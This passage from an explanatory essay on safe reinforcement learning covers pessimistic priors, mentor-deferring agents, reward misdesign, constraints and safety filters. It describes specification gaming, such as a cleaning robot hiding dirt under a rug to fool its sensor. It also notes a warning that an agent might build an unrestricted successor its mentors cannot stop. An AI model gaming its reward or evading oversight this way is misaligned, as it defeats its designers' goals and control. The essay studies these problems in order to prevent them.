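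A high λ penalises distortion heavily, so the agent comes close to maximising its expected return. Lowering λ makes the agent more pessimistic. A designer could also let the adversary choose freely among distributions within a distance ε of Q, measured by KL divergence or total variation. The table shows when each kind of adversary makes the delivery robot inspect.

| What the adversary may do | Robot believes p = 0.0001 | Robot believes p = 0 |
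|---|---|---|
| Make anything up to 1/α times as probable | Inspects if α is between 0.000125 and 0.5 | Always drives in |
| Pay λ per unit of KL divergence | Inspects if λ is between 0.022 and 797 | Always drives in |
| Move up to ε in KL divergence | Inspects if ε is between 0.00004 and 6.9 | Always drives in |
| Move up to ε in total variation | Inspects if ε is between 0.0001 and 0.7999 | Inspects if ε is between 0.0002 and 0.8 |

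The ranges are wide because an inspection reduces the return only slightly. Outside them, the robot drives in if the adversary is too weak and takes the long road if the adversary is too strong.

The right-hand column shows which adversaries can add a missing hypothesis. Under CVaR, the adversary can only multiply the agent's probabilities, so a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero. KL divergence is infinite whenever P′ gives any probability to something that has probability zero under Q, so an adversary with a finite KL limit can't add a missing hypothesis either. A total variation limit restricts only how much probability the adversary moves, so it can give a shaft some probability even if the agent gave it none.

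The designer must still include shafts among the possibilities. Suppose the designer never thought of them and instead lets the adversary add a general disaster worth −1000 to any plan, with probability ε. Driving in, inspecting and taking the long road all become worse by about 1000ε, so their ranking stays the same and the robot still drives in. Pessimism only changes an agent's behaviour if it lowers the value of some plans more than others, and the designer has to supply a reason for the difference.

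Even when the agent lacks the correct hypothesis, the adversary may be able to account for a harmful event that the agent considers possible for another reason. The robot that crossed a bridge on every delivery believed that the bridge either never fails or fails 1 percent of the time. The bridge actually wears out and collapses at crossing 200. The adversary cannot produce a bridge that wears out by reweighting only those two hypotheses. If it can reweight whole histories, it can make a collapse at crossing 200 certain, but this means multiplying the probability of that collapse by about 1,480, which requires α to be below 0.0007.

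If the robot judges each crossing separately, a milder α works for a while. With α = 0.5, the robot keeps using its safety line until it has made 219 safe crossings, so the line is still attached when the bridge collapses. With α = 0.1, it stops using the line after 388, which would be too early for a bridge that lasted 400. Because the robot's estimate of the risk keeps falling, multiplying it by a constant only delays the point at which the robot stops using the line.

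### Decision-makers who know their models are wrong

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a rule of this kind from axioms about rational choice. Their decision-maker has a set of structured models, which have some scientific motivation, and suspects that none of them is true. Around these lie unstructured models, arbitrary distributions that serve only to test how badly a decision could turn out. The value of a decision is

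min over P′ of [ E_P′(utility) + min over Q of c(P′, Q) ],

where Q ranges over the structured models and c penalises distance from them. With a single structured model and a penalty of λ times the KL divergence, this is Hansen and Sargent's rule.

If the penalty for departing from the structured models is infinite, the decision-maker plans for the worst of those models and ignores all others. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that only such a decision-maker is neutral towards misspecification. So a robust planner that considers only a fixed list of environments is cautious about which one is true, but still assumes that the true one is on the list.

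Their rule also depends on the list in one respect. By one of the axioms, the decision-maker should be indifferent between two acts if they are certain to have the same result in every structured model. A robot whose models all rule out shafts must therefore be indifferent between an uninspected shortcut and one it knows to be clear. The rule protects against wrong probabilities and overlooked patterns, but not against an event that every model excludes.

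Learning can also remove the protection. In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, Van Oosten and Wang (2026) construct a set of plausible models by reweighting the posterior, and prove that the set shrinks as the posterior concentrates. This helps if the posterior concentrates on the truth, but if the true model is not among those considered, the set shrinks around a wrong one. They therefore suggest adding a zone of KL divergence ε around each model, which does not shrink as data arrives. If ε is at least the divergence of the truth from the closest model, the decision-maker will not underestimate losses in the long run.

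An ε of 0.037 would protect the robot whose survey of carts and shafts led it to settle on the low-risk hypothesis, since the divergence in that case was 0.036. But a designer can calculate that divergence only if they know the true frequencies, in which case they wouldn't need the zone.

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, each hypothesis is a set of environments. The agent assigns a weight to each set and judges a policy by its worst expected return within each one. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. One example is "the bridge holds for the first 150 crossings, and after that anything may happen". This set includes the environment where the bridge collapses at crossing 200, even though nobody wrote a hypothesis about wear. Even if the robot gave the set a weight of only 1 percent, it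 would put its safety line back on at crossing 151.

The true environment must still belong to one of the sets. This is easier than specifying the true environment exactly, because a set can include many environments. But an agent that plans with very large sets will behave like the robot that allowed every p from 0 to 1 and never left the long road.

### Events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter design an agent that is cautious about novel plans. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and selects them in order, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected return across these models is highest. If four models have probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, an agent with β = 0.8 considers the first two, and an agent with β = 0.9 considers the first three.

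This form of pessimism is cruder than CVaR because it ignores a model's probability once the model is in the set. For the delivery robot that believes p is 0.0001, the set includes the model with a shaft only if β is at least 0.9999. The robot doesn't inspect at any value of β. It drives in if β is below 0.9999, and otherwise takes the long road because an inspection could leave it with −0.2.

Such an agent explores little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a trusted human or policy that can act in its place. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also acts if the worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible value in their theory. A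 delivery robot that expected its mentor to inspect would sometimes hand over control at the fork.

Their main safety theorem covers any event E that a program can recognise from the agent's history within given limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes E before it has happened under the mentor's control is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E·w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment μ, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. By choosing β close enough to 1, designers can make this as small as they like for a given event, without describing the event or even thinking of it.

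The proof uses a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin's probability stays at c_E times that of the true environment. If β is high enough, the twin remains in the agent's set, and any action that triggers E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers some other action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the mentor.

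Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same kind of threat, but the designer had to supply the policy that the threat enforced. Cohen and Hutter's agent attaches a threat to every sufficiently simple event that has not happened yet. The threat disappears when the mentor triggers the event and rewards continue.

A sufficiently pessimistic robot would avoid causing the bridge to collapse under its load, even if none of its models include the bridge's strength. Crossing with a parcel would be unprecedented, so the robot would leave the first attempt to its mentor. The bridge would still collapse if the mentor also thought it was safe and tried to cross with the parcel.

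The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models and that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor. Real rewards must always exceed some positive minimum, so that the agent's worst-case value does not keep reaching zero. The agent's models must also include every environment that a program can simulate within the time and memory limits, or the twins might be missing. Cohen and Hutter accept that this makes exact calculation infeasible except for very simple classes of models.

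β may have to be very close to 1. Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001. To keep the probability of causing E below 1 percent, the designer needs a β of at least 0.9999999. If the mentor acts alone until the true environment's probability rises to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of deferring approaches zero, but they do not prove how long either takes. The agent may also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

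### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains similar results from an agent that maximises its ordinary expected return. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long period of good rewards, the agent therefore believes that it could gain only a little from an unfamiliar scheme but could lose a lot.

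A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best expected return is −1 or lower, on a scale where a constant reward of 1 gives a return of 1. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving a reward of −L forever, its expected return is at most 1 − (L + 1)q, so the mentor takes over if q reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, this happens if the agent assigns a 0.2 percent chance to permanent disaster.

Mentors also take control at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, a period of mentor control begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. The mentors' share of the steps approaches zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, they would still act about 70 percent of the time around step one million and about a quarter of the time around step one billion.

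Ebtekar and Cohen prove that regret against the best mentor grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T steps, so the agent is eventually about as good as that mentor, or better, almost all the time. Cohen and Hutter gave no such rate. However, the bound on the sum of squared shortfalls includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). No single shortfall exceeds 1, so the sum can never exceed T. With L = 999, that term alone is larger than T until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps have passed, so the bound guarantees nothing before then, though the agent may do much better.

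The safety result depends on how simple an event is. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes E before one of its mentors does. Each additional bit doubles the L that is needed. An event that takes 50 bits to describe requires an L above 10¹⁵ even if C is zero, and the performance guarantee becomes weaker as L grows. A larger L also makes the protection last longer after mentors have set a precedent. If L is a thousand times the minimum for some event, the agent will not cause it until the mentors have done so 36 times.

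The performance guarantee requires the prior to include the true environment, and it depends on that environment's prior probability. The safety proof requires the prior to include, for every simple event, the hypothesis that −L follows it. Ebtekar and Cohen meet both requirements by using a universal prior over all computable environments. No computer can calculate with this prior exactly, and a smaller prior may omit the hypothesis that would have made the agent cautious.

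The agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad. It may be unable to achieve an easily described result that its mentors cannot achieve, because it would have to be the first to do so. Some moments count as novel only because their position in time is easy to describe, so the agent might hand over control at its millionth step just because it is the millionth. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might create a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who took over the original agent could be unable to stop that successor.

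### Caution learned from experience

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested a practical form of pessimism on tasks in which nobody told the agent what was safe. In the first task, the agent saw a handwritten digit and could either guess which digit it was, which earned a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, or ask for help, which always earned 0.25. After training, the agent saw pictures of clothes or letters instead. A person would probably ask for help, but an ordinary neural network trained on the digits did so for less than 2 percent of the clothes.

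The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards, each with a different random initialisation and order of examples, and treated them as samples from a posterior. Their method, k-of-N, repeatedly draws N of these predicted reward functions and adjusts the policy to do better under the k that are worst for it. As N grows, this approximates maximising CVaR at α = k/N. Their most cautious setting was 1-of-20.

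When the agent prepared for one picture at a time, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help with 89 percent of the clothes and 68 percent of the letters, but only 2 percent of new digits. The letters it didn't ask about, such as o and s, tended to look like digits. When the agent had to choose a single policy for all the pictures, the policy asked for help with only 29 percent of the clothes and 6 percent of the letters. The adversary then had to choose reward functions that were bad on average over thousands of pictures, so it could not use the worst one for each picture.

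In another task, help was available only when a signal appeared in the picture, and asking for it at other times was the worst action. The cautious policies asked for help with unfamiliar pictures when the signal was present. When the signal was absent, they never asked, and chose digits that carried a small penalty if wrong.

A driving task required planning over many steps. The car earned 1 point for each space it moved forward and lost points equal to twice its speed if it hit an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, so the agent never saw a collision on the road. In the test, they also appeared on the road. Ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed, while the more cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and those networks supplied the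 worst cases that the cautious policies planned for.

Here a learned prior contained a danger that its designers had not described, but only because some networks happened to generalise in the right way. If all 2,000 had treated obstacles on the road as harmless, no choice of k and N would have slowed the car. Caution also depended on enough data. With only 1 percent of the digits and some noise in the rewards, the networks had not learned that asking for help always gave about the same reward, and stronger pessimism did not make the agent ask more often.

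Mohammedalamen and colleagues considered only uncertainty about rewards and assumed that the agent knew where its actions led. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, studied uncertainty about the effects of actions. They trained networks to predict these effects in a variety of simulated environments, then placed the agent in a new one, such as one where it drove a wider car than any in training. The agent scored each plan by the worse half of its predicted returns. In four such tasks, their method earned more reward with fewer failures than other learning methods. A second version scored each plan by its average predicted return, minus a penalty for the predicted probability of reaching a catastrophic state. This version required the designers to label which states in the training environments were catastrophic.

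### The price of pessimism

An agent can be too pessimistic to be useful. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good. In the delivery robot example, whether a given α helps depends on what the robot already believes. If the true value of p is 0.01 and α is also 0.01, a robot that wrongly believes p is 0.0001 acts as though it were 0.01 and correctly inspects. But a robot that already believes p is 0.01 acts as though a shaft were certain, so it takes the long road and gives up 0.79 on every delivery.

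Moderate pessimism sacrifices little when an inspection is available and uses few resources. If p really is 0.0001, the robot with α = 0.01 gives up only 0.1 per delivery by inspecting. The loss is much greater if the only cautious option is to do nothing, or if every option carries some danger. A surgical robot that delays an operation because of unlikely complications may let the patient die of the disease.

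A mentor can limit these losses, but must be competent in every situation in which the agent hands over control. Cohen and Hutter point out that this is easier than supervising the agent, because a mentor who would never accidentally cause a disaster might still fail to recognise a complicated plan that leads to one. But the mentor has to take over in whatever situation the agent has created. If a robot stops halfway across a failing bridge and asks for help, even a mentor who would never have driven onto the bridge may be unable to save the robot. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that researchers still need to study whether mentors can avoid bad events from such positions.

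The designer must also choose α, β or L, and the right value depends on how wrong the prior is. Turning a believed risk of 0.0001 into the true risk of 0.01 requires an α of 0.01, but a designer who knew the true risk could correct p instead. More often, a designer suspects that some of the agent's probabilities are wrong by a factor of up to a hundred without knowing which. A single α then covers errors wherever they occur, but it also makes the agent needlessly cautious wherever the probabilities were right. Designers can reduce this needless caution by making the agent pessimistic only about certain beliefs, such as how often shortcuts hide shafts, though they then have to know which beliefs to distrust.

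## Whether a prior is easier to get right than a rule

Premise 4 is that designers can write a good enough distribution over environments more easily than they can write good enough rules. Either way, they must supply something the agent can't work out for itself, and they need a way to find their mistakes before the agent acts on them.

| What the designer writes | What the designer has to know | How to check it before use | What happens if the designer forgets a danger |
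|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty in the reward | How bad each harm is compared with success at the task | Work out which risks the agent would accept | The harm has no effect on the agent's score |
| A limit on harm | How to measure each harm and how much is acceptable | Count violations in tests | Nothing limits that harm |
| A rule about acts | Which acts are dangerous and how to recognise them | Read a record of what the agent did | The agent is free to do the dangerous act |
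| A prior | Which environments are possible and how likely each is | Compare its predictions with data | The agent is certain that the danger doesn't exist |

A planner needs a penalty for each harm as well as a prior, so a designer who relies on planning has to get both right.

A prior is also hard to check when the danger is rare. Someone would have to inspect about 30,000 shortcuts and find no shafts to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one shortcut in ten thousand hides a shaft. A robot's operators only have to read the log of its test deliveries to check that it obeys a rule never to enter an uninspected shortcut. But they can't learn from the log whether the rule covers every danger.

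### Driving rewards that tolerate crashes

Much of the evidence on specification errors concerns rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. For nine of those ten, they could calculate whether the reward function gave a higher return to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination or to a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the higher return to the car that crashes.

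They also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a completed trip earns 1, a crash halfway earns −10, and staying parked earns 0. Driving is then worthwhile if the car completes more than ten trips per crash. If each trip is 10 km long, the break-even rate is one crash every 105 km. A designer who wanted 500,000 km between crashes would have to set the penalty for a crash at about 50,000 times the reward for a completed trip.

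Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scored better than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The comparison is rough, because Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenagers' crash rate by multiplying the ordinary rate for their age by 37. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing game, to which road safety standards don't apply.

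More accurate beliefs would not have fixed these rewards. Under seven of them, a planner that knew everything about traffic would still choose to drive when it was certain to crash halfway, rather than stay parked. However, the mistake was easy to find with a few lines of calculation and no training, so designers who rely on penalties can at least check which risks they have accepted.

One argument for a mild crash penalty is that a car learning by trial and error crashes a lot at first, and if the penalty is large, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. A planner that already has a good model of driving would not need to start with a small penalty, because it can work out how to avoid crashes without crashing first.

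In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward also contained advice about how to drive, adding or subtracting points for things like staying near the centre of the lane or changing lanes. This advice is usually sound, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from someone who is driving erratically. A reward can also omit something important, such as the passengers' comfort, in which case a car rewarded for progress has no reason to avoid harsh braking.

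### Experts who spoiled a correct reward

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at what it did, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, do this for an hour each.

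The task was set in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct answer was 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it.

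Even so, 97 percent of the participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent. The food and water could be in different corners each time, and 53 percent submitted a reward that led to the wrong behaviour in at least one arrangement. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards were correct, compared with only 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

One participant ranked the four conditions and assigned rewards of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. Under these rewards, the agent did best by staying at the water and drinking indefinitely, because it earned 0.3 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. Most participants ranked the conditions in this way. Only 30 percent mentioned that an agent adds up its rewards over time, and overlooking this was the main reason the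 rankings went wrong.

Trial and error also led people to reject good rewards. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier arrangements. Fifteen of them had also tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 over all of training with DDQN, a variant of the DQN algorithm, and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

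This was a single toy task, but the error rate is more worrying because the task was so simple. The study also gives some support to premise 4. The participants added hints to help a learning algorithm. An ideal planner needs no hints, so its designer could have kept the simple reward. But the participants had been told exactly what the agent should achieve, whereas the designer of a delivery robot would have to work that out first and would also need the prior.

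*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that when an agent learns its reward from data, a sufficiently small average error on test data guarantees a policy close to the best. However, a learned reward with low test error can still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimising it leads the agent into situations that were rare in the data. A prior can likewise predict almost perfectly on average and still be ruinously wrong about shafts.

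### Limits stated as percentages

Some requirements are much easier to state as limits than as penalties. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained video game characters. In one task, a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time, and having energy left 99 percent of the time.

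The first attempt to get this behaviour used fixed penalties. Each penalty could take one of seven sizes, and a separate agent was trained for every combination. When the marker was the only requirement, all seven agents met it. When the lava requirement was added, only 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and did well at the main task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents met them all and did well at the main task.

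In Roy and colleagues' alternative, the designer sets the percentages and the training algorithm adjusts the penalties. A percentage has an obvious meaning, which a limit on total cost often lacks. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who had to train an agent without constraints just to find sensible cost limits.

An agent given five requirements met them all but made no progress towards its goal. It succeeded once the researchers also required it to reach the goal in 99 percent of runs, and gave the ordinary reward for progress more weight until it met that requirement. The agents with constraints trained for 10 million steps and those with fixed penalties for only 3 million, so the comparison somewhat favours the constraints.

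A game designer can decide that 90 percent looks right without knowing the map or the probability of anything in it, so a limit on frequency is easier to write here than a penalty or a prior. But such a limit suits harms that the agent can recover from. It works for a game character that is allowed to stand in lava 1 percent of the time, but not for a delivery robot that could fall into a shaft, because the robot wouldn't recover from the first fall.

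Designers sometimes know what kind of limit an agent needs but not its value. Yifru and Baheri (2024) point out in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* that experts may write limits that are too strict or that overlook risks. In their method, the designer supplies a template such as "always stay at least d metres from an obstacle", together with a few examples of safe and unsafe runs. The algorithm estimates d while it trains the agent, and a human expert labels new runs as safe or unsafe. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents that had the true limits from the start.

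This makes a rule more like a prior. The template defines a set of possible rules, and the examples help choose among them. If the safe distance depends on the robot's load but the template doesn't include load, no single value of d will be right for every load, and more labels won't help. The method also needs examples of unsafe runs, which someone has to obtain from accidents, simulations or judgement.

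### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

A constraint can repair a bad reward if the designer knows what is wrong with it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a room of 25 squares with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The robot should carry the dirt to the bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts squares with no visible dirt, so it scores just as well by covering the dirt with a rug, or by picking it up and never delivering it.

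An agent trained only on the sensor's count covered two pieces and delivered none. Osei then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for each piece it covered and for any piece it was still carrying at the end. This agent covered none and delivered two of the four. The sensor gave both agents the same final score of 23 out of 24.

The penalty works because it measures the sensor's error exactly. Every piece of dirt that disappears from view is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's hands, so

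sensor gain = pieces delivered + pieces covered or still carried.

If a designer stops the robot after K pieces of cheating, the number delivered must be at least the sensor gain minus K in every run, not just on average. But the equation holds only if the list of ways to cheat is complete. If the robot could also push dirt behind a cupboard, it could raise the sensor's count without delivering anything or incurring a penalty.

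Osei tested a fixed penalty rather than a hard limit, used one room layout, and gave the penalised agent more training. That agent also learned from 20 recorded runs of honest cleaning, which supplied half the examples in each round of training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the penalty. It finished the run still carrying one piece.

A planner that was uncertain about the reward would not automatically have done better. It would need to consider it possible that the sensor's count was not the real goal, and to have some evidence about what the real goal was. Inverse reward design could lead it to consider that possibility, but only if the set of possible rewards distinguished clean squares from covered ones. The designer would then have to represent the same distinction that is explicit in Osei's penalty.

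### Where designers get their priors

Designers take most of a prior from a simulator, recorded data or a trained model, rather than writing down a probability for every possible environment by hand. Each of these sources leaves something out.

A simulator gives one prediction of what will happen, to which designers can add an allowance for error. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* formalises this as a set of environments,

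F₀ = { f : |f − μ₀| ≤ u },

where μ₀ is the simulator's prediction of the next state and u is the largest error the designer expects. An agent can then train in simulation to stay safe in every environment in F₀. Designers can also vary the simulator's settings at random during training, which makes the range of settings part of the prior.

Suppose an agent learns to drive in a simulator where the road's friction coefficient varies from 0.6 to 1. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs between 5.1 and 8.5 metres to stop on these roads, so an agent that allows for the worst case keeps 8.5 metres clear. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the car needs 51 metres. Training on more roads from the same range would not prepare the agent for this. A designer who used that range to set a minimum distance would make the same mistake. But a rule to slow down whenever the tyres slip could help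 on ice even if nobody had thought of ice.

Simulators can nevertheless be good enough to start from. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* trained a cautious policy for a remote-controlled race car in a simulator built from the laws of physics. The real car then improved on that policy while driving around three tyres to reach a goal. In five repetitions, it roughly doubled its reward and stayed within its safety limit throughout. In five simulated tasks, agents trained under one set of dynamics also stayed within their limits when training continued under another. These tests show that the method can cope with particular errors in a simulator, but a designer can't work out from them how large u should be for a new machine.

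Recorded data from earlier tasks can replace a simulator. In another test, the agent learned its first policy from two million recorded steps of a navigation task, using a method that penalises actions whose effects the data leave uncertain. Such data usually underrepresent dangers, because people avoid dangerous situations when they can. The amount of data needed can also be very large, as Rimon and colleagues' results on training environments showed.

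Language models are a third source. They learn from text about far more situations than any one robot encounters, including accidents. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a language model could supply background knowledge for a prior, or a description of what counts as harm, but warns that the description may be unreliable. A model trained on text about bridges might supply the hypothesis that the delivery robot's designer forgot, that a bridge can fail under a heavy load. But a planner also needs to know how likely that is for the bridge in front of it, and text may contain little information about that.

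### Written limits and uncertain models

Designers can use both a limit and a probability distribution. In several methods, people write the limit and the agent uses its uncertainty to decide which actions are sure to stay within it.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) combines pessimism about safety with optimism about what the agent could learn. The designer supplies a cost function and a budget, but the agent doesn't know how its actions affect the world, so it forms a set of plausible models from its data. The algorithm permits a policy only if the policy's expected cost stays within the budget under even the worst of these models.

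At first, the agent can use only policies that the designers know to be safe. It chooses the permitted policy with the most uncertain effects, and assumes whichever plausible model makes that policy most informative. The results narrow the set of models, which lets the agent permit more policies. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximises its reward.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the worst plausible cost of a known policy is 7. The agent calculates an upper limit on how much the cost could change if it switched to a slightly different policy. If that limit is 2, the new policy costs at most 9 and is permitted. If the limit is 4, the new policy might cost 11, so the agent has to wait until more data bring the worst plausible cost of the known policy down to 6.

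A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, for a δ the designer chooses. The proof assumes that the world responds smoothly, meaning that a small change in an action makes only a small difference to what follows, and it needs a known bound on how complicated the response can be. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for the speed of a car, but a bridge may hold 9 kilograms and collapse under 10. Designers could allow for very abrupt changes, but the agent would then learn almost nothing about 10 kilograms from its crossings with 9.

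The proof also requires a lot of exploration. For a given accuracy, the number of episodes required grows with at least the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* avoids the separate period of exploration. Its agent has a cautious policy that it can switch to at any time. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to the worst cost it expects if it takes the action and then switches to the cautious policy. It takes the action only if the total is below the budget, and otherwise switches immediately. With a budget of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, it may take an action with a worst expected further cost of 5, but not one with a worst expected further cost of 7.

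During planning, the agent treats a switch to the cautious policy as the end of the run and counts a low estimate of the reward that policy would get from there. This gives the agent a reason to find better routes that don't require a switch. The proof makes smoothness assumptions like those of As and colleagues. It also assumes that F₀ contains the true environment and that the cautious policy satisfies the limit in every environment in F₀. If the simulator's error is larger than u, the cautious policy may be unsafe.

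A backup controller can also protect an agent against small risks that add up. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes an agent that may act freely as long as a simple backup controller could still bring it back to a known safe region within a set number of steps. The risk permitted for the whole run is divided among its steps. For example, a 1 percent risk over 1,000 steps allows 0.001 percent per step. The designers must supply both the backup controller and a region that the agent can never leave once inside, provided that controller is in charge.

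In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use neither a prior over how the world works nor an assumption of smoothness. They train a neural network to predict the next state, then measure its errors on data it has not seen. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a margin for future ones. With 99 test errors and a target of 95 percent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. A new error will fall within that margin with probability at least 95 percent, provided the new situation is drawn from the same distribution as the test data.

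A second calculation then checks whether every state within the margins stays inside a safe region that the designer has written down. The margins are valid only for conditions like those in the test data. If the robot was empty in every test crossing, they guarantee nothing about a loaded robot. Ma and colleagues have replaced the assumption that the true environment is in the prior with the assumption that the future resembles the test data, and the new assumption can fail for the same reason.

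### A safety filter that doesn't depend on the task

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that safety limits need not stop an agent from learning to do its job well, though engineers often worry that they will. A safety filter checks each action an agent proposes and replaces it if it's unsafe. A perfect filter replaces an action only when it could lead to a state from which the agent might be unable to avoid disaster.

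The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Every action the agent takes in this protected environment has a safe effect, so the agent can learn with any ordinary algorithm. The filter allows every policy that is always safe, so the best policy the agent can learn earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original environment, as long as the agent keeps the same filter when deployed. Designers can reuse the filter for a new task if the dangers and the effects of actions haven't changed.

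This somewhat supports the Safety Gym paper's conjecture that safety requirements are easier to reuse if designers keep them separate from the task. But all the difficulty is now in building the filter, because someone has to list the disasters and work out every state from which the agent could always avoid them.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car in two tasks, with five repetitions of each. The first filter simulated the car taking the proposed action and then trying to stop, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. No run with this filter had a violation. The second filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with two standard methods that had no filter. Agents with either filter eventually earned at least as much reward as agents without one. The first filter's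 result depended on an accurate simulation and on stopping always being safe in these tasks, which it would not be on a railway crossing, for example.

A perfect filter depends on which outcomes are possible under the prior, but not on how probable they are. If a designer gives shafts a probability of one in a million when the true figure is one in a hundred, the filter still blocks the way. It fails only if the designer has left shafts out of the prior altogether.

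The drawback is that the filter accepts no risk. When inspections can miss a shaft, the planner enters after enough clear readings. The filter would keep the robot on the long road forever, because no number of clear readings can completely rule out a shaft. To allow some risk, the designer has to reintroduce probabilities.

### A bound on harm without a written rule

Bengio and colleagues try to do without a written description of what the agent must avoid. They consider a set of different theories of the world, all compatible with the evidence, one of which is true. If the true theory is in the minority, the average of the theories' estimates may badly underestimate the danger of an action. The highest estimate cannot be too low, because it is at least as high as the true theory's.

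Real theories differ in plausibility, so the method keeps only some of them. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least κ times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If four theories have probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, κ = 0.1 keeps the first three and κ = 0.05 keeps all four. The agent then takes the highest probability of harm under any of the kept theories, and a guardrail blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit C.

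The guarantee holds because, under Bayes' rule, the expected value of 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability never increases when that theory generates the data. The chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior probability. If κ is smaller than that bound, the agent always keeps the true theory, and the highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the true one.

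If the true theory had a prior probability of 1 percent, for example, a guarantee that holds with 95 percent probability would need a κ below 0.0005. An agent with such a small κ keeps many improbable theories, and any one of them can block an action. If the true theory had a prior probability of zero, no κ would be small enough.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a gambling problem with ten actions and 1,024 equally probable theories about their rewards. To imitate a conflict between profit and safety, they made the machine explode and end the run if a reward exceeded a threshold. With a very small κ, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a κ close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were common. With values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over all the theories.

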